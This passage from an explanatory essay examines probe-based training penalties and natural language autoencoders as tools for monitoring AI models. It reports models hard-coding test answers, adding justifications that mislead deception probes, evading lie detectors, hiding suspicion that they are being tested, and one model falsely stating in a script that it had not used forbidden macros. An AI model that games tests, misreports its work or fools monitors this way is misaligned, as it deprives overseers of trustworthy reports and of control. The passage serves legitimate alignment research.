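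An invented example shows what this kind of training favours. Suppose a model's general solutions are right half the time, while hard-coding always passes the test. The probe scores general solutions low, plain hard-coding high, and hard-coding with a justification fairly low.

| Response | Task reward | Probe score | Total, *λ* = 1 | Total, *λ* = 3 | Total, *λ* = 1, with KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
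| General solution | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Hard-coded | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.7 | −0.13 |
| Hard-coded and justified | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Without the probe, hard-coding is the best choice and a justification adds nothing. A moderate penalty makes hard-coding with a justification the best choice, and a penalty three times as large makes the general solution best.

The last column assumes that the original model wrote general solutions 90% of the time, plain hard-coding 9.9% and justified hard-coding 0.1%. If training makes a model always write one kind of response, and that kind originally had probability *p*, the KL divergence is −ln *p*. With a weight of 0.1, the KL term subtracts 0.01, 0.23 and 0.69 respectively. The larger deductions for rarer responses make the general solution score highest even with the moderate probe penalty. The KL term alone would not do this,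 because without the probe plain hard-coding would still total 0.77, compared with 0.49 for the general solution.

Developers can include the missing term by tracing the probe's score back through the network, as the experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) do. When the probe stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied it completely but kept complying with harmful requests. Fel and colleagues compared training with and without the term on a task in which models could cheat. The original probe remained largely reliable after training without the term, but training with it substantially degraded the probe, even when the cheating stopped. In most of their settings, a newly fitted probe could still find the concept.

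So adding a probe's reading to the training score selects activations for how they look to the probe only if the reading enters the update in certain ways. But the argument excludes only direct pressure on the activations. As Fel and colleagues point out, leaving out that pressure doesn't freeze the activations, because every update to the weights can still change them.

### A justification that misleads the probe

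Changed text misleads the probe even on the original model, whose activations have not been changed by training, so the text alone is responsible. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was asked to write a function that sums a series, but its function always returned 12, the answer in the visible test. The model added that returning the expected output directly is common practice and acceptable for simple tasks.

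This is possible because the probe measures a network's activations on "Yes", which depend on all the preceding text, including the justification. If the justification makes hard-coding seem legitimate, the claim to have responded truthfully looks less like a lie. The training resembles approval training with the probe in place of the rater, and it similarly produces text that makes a bad answer score well.

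People who distrust a model's explanation might therefore turn to its activations and find that the same explanation has affected them too. A single paragraph could persuade a human reviewer and also keep the probe from detecting deception, although Taufeeque and colleagues didn't test the justifications on people.

Some responses that score low on the probe don't mislead the user. In one case, Llama 3 70B warned the user that its function was a hack to pass a single test and offered to write a proper one if given more tests. The Obfuscation Atlas calls this "strategic honesty" and presents it with the other changed texts. The function is useless, but the user knows that, so a low deception score seems right. Training against the probe penalises deception, not bad code, so a model can avoid the penalty by admitting that its code is a hack.

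Comparing the trained model with the original reveals drift in the activations but not a misleading justification, because the probe does not flag the justification in either model. The hidden tests reveal both problems because they check only the function, not the model's justification for it. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that activation drift may not be a major worry in reinforcement learning, but that developers need proper validation to rule out misleading justifications.

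### Settings that produced honest models

The Atlas experiments also show that training against a probe can work. With a KL penalty weighted at 0.1, training with deception probes reliably produced honest models. When the KL penalty and the penalty for triggering the probe were both strong enough, models performed about as well as those trained without any incentive to hard-code. The probes had been trained on chat conversations, yet training against them steered the models away from hard-coding, a form of cheating the probes hadn't been trained to detect. Developers would need this kind of generalization if they can't foresee how a model will cheat.

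KL regularization probably helps in two ways. It penalizes unusual text, as in the invented example, and it should also limit the drift that makes the probe inaccurate, because it keeps the model close to the original. Taufeeque and colleagues write in the conference abstract that strong penalties and KL regularization "reliably yield" honest models, but they make a weaker claim in the abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas* on FAR.AI's website, where these "can yield" honest models.

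Two of the same researchers, Cundy and Gleave (2025), had found similar conditions on a different task in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Reinforcement learning with a lie detector could produce models that evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of the lies or the KL penalty was high enough. A method that learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

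Even training that acts directly on the activations can improve honesty if researchers keep updating the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* updated its probes after every step and measured honesty by whether a model under pressure contradicted beliefs it had stated elsewhere. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability. New probes still detected dishonesty almost perfectly afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99.

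The same method worked less cleanly against harmful answers. The models rarely refused harmful requests outright, and a large share of their replies was disrupted text. Fel and colleagues revisited this problem, taking the probe's readings from a frozen copy of the original model, which doesn't change during training. The trained models became less harmful for the same level of usefulness, and their activations remained easier to monitor. However, persuasive text can still mislead the frozen copy.

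### Evidence from other tasks

The Atlas results come from one coding task with short functions, and a similar experiment partly contradicts them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on harder programming problems in which the model could cheat by interfering with the tests. They ran each setting with ten random seeds. With a simple probe penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. The models first wrote text that the probe misjudged. Once cheating was common, their activations also shifted, so the probe rated the same text as less deceptive than it did when reading the original model's activations. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to cause this shift.

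Their finding doesn't refute the mathematics, because their penalty also left out the term that acts directly on the activations. It does suggest the indirect effects can be large. A penalty changes what a model writes, further training reinforces that text, and the activations change as a result. Learning to present its cheating as normal work might change how a model represents cheating more than cheating openly would. If so, the same process could be occurring in both experiments, with the penalty adding to the drift in one and making little difference in the other. Wong and colleagues' results don't establish this explanation, and developers would have to recheck their probes whether or not it is correct.

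Differences between the experiments may also matter. Wong and colleagues' model was much smaller. Before training, their main probe caught only about half of the cheating and wrongly flagged about 10% of legitimate answers. They also list the earlier Atlas experiment among those that needed prompting, fine-tuning or length penalties to make models cheat, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues describe the hard-coding as arising naturally.

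Wong and colleagues had more success when they discarded the responses that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. The activations then showed no drift, although some models still learned to cheat in text that the probe misjudged. In two tasks outside programming, they also used a more sensitive probe and easier problems. In medical chats, the resulting models agreed with a patient's wrong diagnosis no more often than models trained without a reward for doing so. In biographies, the same changes reduced invented facts only slightly. The biography probe had caught 68% of the bad examples in its own dataset but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

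A probe penalty can therefore work outside the Atlas task, but only if the probe detects the kind of misconduct that training produces. No setting in these experiments, including a KL weight of 0.1, is likely to suit every task. A tight limit on drift from the original model does little harm when that model can already write the correct function, but could do much more if training had to teach it something far beyond its existing abilities.

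In all of the coding experiments, the researchers could also check the answers. They used hidden tests to find out which functions were hard-coded, and so which settings had made the model honest and which had improved its excuses. Developers who trained a model to explain liver injuries would have no such tests for the mechanism it proposed. If the probe's score fell during training, they would find it hard to tell whether the explanations had become more honest or only better at evading the probe.

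## Natural language autoencoders: activations translated into text by a model

A probe detects only the property that researchers trained it to detect, so it can't reveal a mechanism of liver injury that nobody thought to look for. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a method in which one model describes an activation in English and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description. This gives people a written explanation of the activation, but training scores the description by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, not by whether readers like it.

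### Training on reconstruction

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a more restricted form. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use English as that form. They take a target model's activations at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale them to length 1. They keep the target model's weights fixed and train two modified copies of it. The verbalizer receives the activations in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about them. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, is trained to reproduce the activations from that description alone.

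The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the fraction is 0.70.

Plain copies of the target model write nonsense when they receive an activation instead of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4.

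Reinforcement learning then raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8. In each step, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activations from them. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the descriptions that led to smaller reconstruction errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors. A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising.

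### Suspicion, hidden motives and edited descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. They chose 50 random positions in each of the model's transcripts, generated a description for each position, and had a grader model flag the transcript if any description referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the descriptions showed suspicion in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced any. They also showed suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

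Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its beliefs. When they made test prompts more realistic, the measured suspicion stayed the same or fell on all eleven tests, although some differences were within the noise. It also rose and fell as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use. They object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond the same way, so the checks don't confirm that the model believes it is being tested.

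The method also missed suspicion that the model stated in its text. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own text did. Even descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. The absence of a thought from a description is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't have it.

In another case, the descriptions contradicted the written output. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task whose instructions forbade macros, and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's text never mentioned a grader.

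The researchers tested the autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose odd behaviour had a known cause. Others had trained the model to exploit 47 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. It had learned about the biases from documents describing an invented academic paper. An AI auditor had to discover the common cause of the behaviour without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found, but it helped the auditor connect them to their cause.

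The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and asked it to write the second. The description of the activation at the end of the first line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". In that description, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When they added this difference with enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

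That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations and applied the difference in the same way. This made odd answers more common than a random change to the activations did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the internal state affects the choice but could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The experiment was also fragile, and apparently didn't work with the public version of the model.

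### Two descriptions with the same score

Nobody rates the descriptions, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for pleasing a reader. Unlike posterior matching in Scientist AI, training also discourages some omissions. If the theft of the SmartVault's diamond had a large effect on the activation, a description that left it out would make the activation harder to rebuild. However, the theft's effect could still fall within the 20% to 40% of the variance that the rebuilt activations fail to capture.

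Reconstruction gives much less protection against false statements. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 0.8 for the subject (a drug and the liver) and 0.6 for harm. The verbalizer writes one of these descriptions, each half the time:

- "The model has concluded that the drug harms the liver."
- "The model expects toxicologists to conclude that the drug harms the liver."

The reconstructor learns the numbers that best fit each description. Both descriptions accompany the same activation, so it learns 0.8 and 0.6 for both. Each description then has zero error and earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one. But a reader would take the first to mean that the model believes something, and the second to mean only that it expects people to say it. If 0.6 actually represents expert opinion, the first description misleads the reader about the model's belief.

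Training could teach the verbalizer to distinguish the model's conclusion from expert opinion if the activation represented them differently and the two often disagreed in the training text. When experts are nearly always right, the two rarely disagree, so distinguishing them improves the score very little. The verbalizer's wording may then depend on the warm start. The KL penalty keeps the verbalizer close to summaries by Claude, a chat model whose training probably included human approval. Readers' tastes could therefore influence the descriptions even though no reader scored them.

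Šekrst and Geld point out that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is softening bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the explanation with "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the reconstruction score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

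Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using the angle between the original and rebuilt activations as the reconstruction error. Changing a single detail to make a description false, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description that mentioned a user's question about trademark compliance, increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of a different conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

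The original description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations tested, the margin of error includes the 50% expected from guessing. Denamganaï tested only claims about the conversation, because nobody knows which claims about what the model was thinking are true.

### Invented details

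Errors of this kind are common. The description of the rhyming couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the topic, and that claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. Claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm what they find with other methods.

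They also deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. The rate of false claims still stayed roughly flat during training, though this difference might be expected to reduce it gradually. The difference was noisy, and false claims related to the topic helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* suggests that training may only weakly discourage false claims. It reversed 1,517 specific claims in a released autoencoder's descriptions, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher.

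Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found a worse trend. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative but also contained more unsupported claims. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, more than 75% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. This figure may overstate the errors, because a claim about the model's plans could be correct without support in the text.

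Lek and colleagues also identify useful information that reconstruction doesn't reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but north and south average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no more accurate than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, "north or south" helps by ruling out east. Flow-NLA limited the growth of unsupported claims while keeping much of the gain in information, but its reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

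Developers can reward true claims directly when they can check them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model judge the descriptions' claims about the source text during a short final stage of training, which made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, an easy way to avoid false claims. The judge also can't check claims about the target model's reasoning, which are the claims people most need from the descriptions.

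### Checks for hidden codes

A description can also mislead people if the verbalizer and reconstructor use words differently from how people do. If the verbalizer wrote "safe" for every toxic drug and "toxic" for every safe one, the reconstructor would learn the reversed meanings and rebuild the activations just as accurately, but people reading the descriptions would be wrong about every drug. The warm start makes this unlikely because both models begin with ordinary meanings, but the reconstruction score would not penalise such a reversal if it arose.

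Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. In Denamganaï's tests, a typical paraphrase moved the rebuilt activation 2.1% of the way towards that of another conversation, although about one paraphrase in 20 moved it more than 25% of the way.

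These results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against reversed meanings. A paraphrase would turn "safe" into "harmless", and a reconstructor that had learned to decode "safe" as "toxic" might well decode "harmless" the same way.

A better test for such codes is to replace the reconstructor with one that never trained with the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* ran this test on small models, using artificial stories whose facts were known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording. Where the descriptions carried codes, the original reconstructor depended on 53% to 89% of the claims, while an independent one depended on only 8% to 23%. True claims helped both reconstructors. These results show that reconstruction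 training can produce such codes in small models, but not that it has done so in Claude.

### Whether the text describes the target model or the verbalizer

A description might also be accurate and still reveal nothing about the target model's internals. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues raised this objection to earlier methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026; first version September 2025). They use "privileged information" to mean what someone can learn from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. They studied Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a model not trained for the task, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions about activations.

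One standard benchmark consists of questions about facts related to something the target model has just read, such as a country's currency. Li and colleagues gave a plain copy of the target model the original text and the question, but no activations. They also trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had a plain model answer from the reconstruction. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

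| Question | LIT, from activations | Plain model, from the original text | Plain model, from the reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

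On average, LIT did no better than a model given the input text instead of the activations. LIT could have answered correctly by reconstructing that text from the activations and using information stored in its own weights, so the benchmark can't show that it extracts information stored in the target model.

To separate what the target model knew from what the verbalizer knew, Li and colleagues taught a target model facts about invented people, with invented foods, sports and countries. Verbalizers that hadn't learned these facts answered no questions about them correctly. They then taught similar facts only to the verbalizer, so the target model knew nothing about these people. LIT still answered 12% to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the topic. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses may explain the lowest scores but not the highest.

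Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, but parts of their critique apply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all their benchmarks of informativeness, and that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. In the auditing test, the verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it had already been trained on the documents about reward-model biases. When it wrote about such biases, the information might have come from that training rather than from the activation. The auditor would still find the right cause, because both models were trained on the same documents, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the target model's activation represented the biases at that moment.

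Some evidence suggests that the activations mattered. Autoencoders trained on a later layer of the same model didn't mention reward models, although they started with the same knowledge. Bazzani and Mossing answer the critique more directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model didn't report when asked directly.

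This information was still about the document, and Claude Opus 4.8 could extract much of it from the text alone. There is weaker evidence that the descriptions reveal the target model's reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Scores improved early in training, but neither longer training nor their changes to the method helped further. They cite another study in which several activation-based methods, including autoencoders, predicted whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour no better than methods using the transcript alone.

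### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers specific questions about activations instead of writing an open description of them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach behind LIT with more varied training. The roughly one million examples included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review is positive, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. Training doesn't require a second model to rebuild the activations, because the researchers already know the correct answers.

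The oracles also worked on models that had learned new information the oracles had never learned. When models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test with invented people, oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, untrained models answered about 5%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. These results make it harder to argue that the oracles were only reporting their own knowledge. Most answers were still wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

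A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can give a plausible reply without reading much from the activation. An autoencoder gets no such hint, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such mentions to investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%.

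Like the SmartVault's reporter, an oracle is trained on questions whose answers people already know, so it could be a human simulator. The autoencoder doesn't need such labels, but its reward gives the same score to any two descriptions that lead to the same rebuilt activation. Auditors could compare the two tools' answers, but agreement would be only modest evidence if both tools started as copies of the same model, since they could share its biases in interpreting activations.
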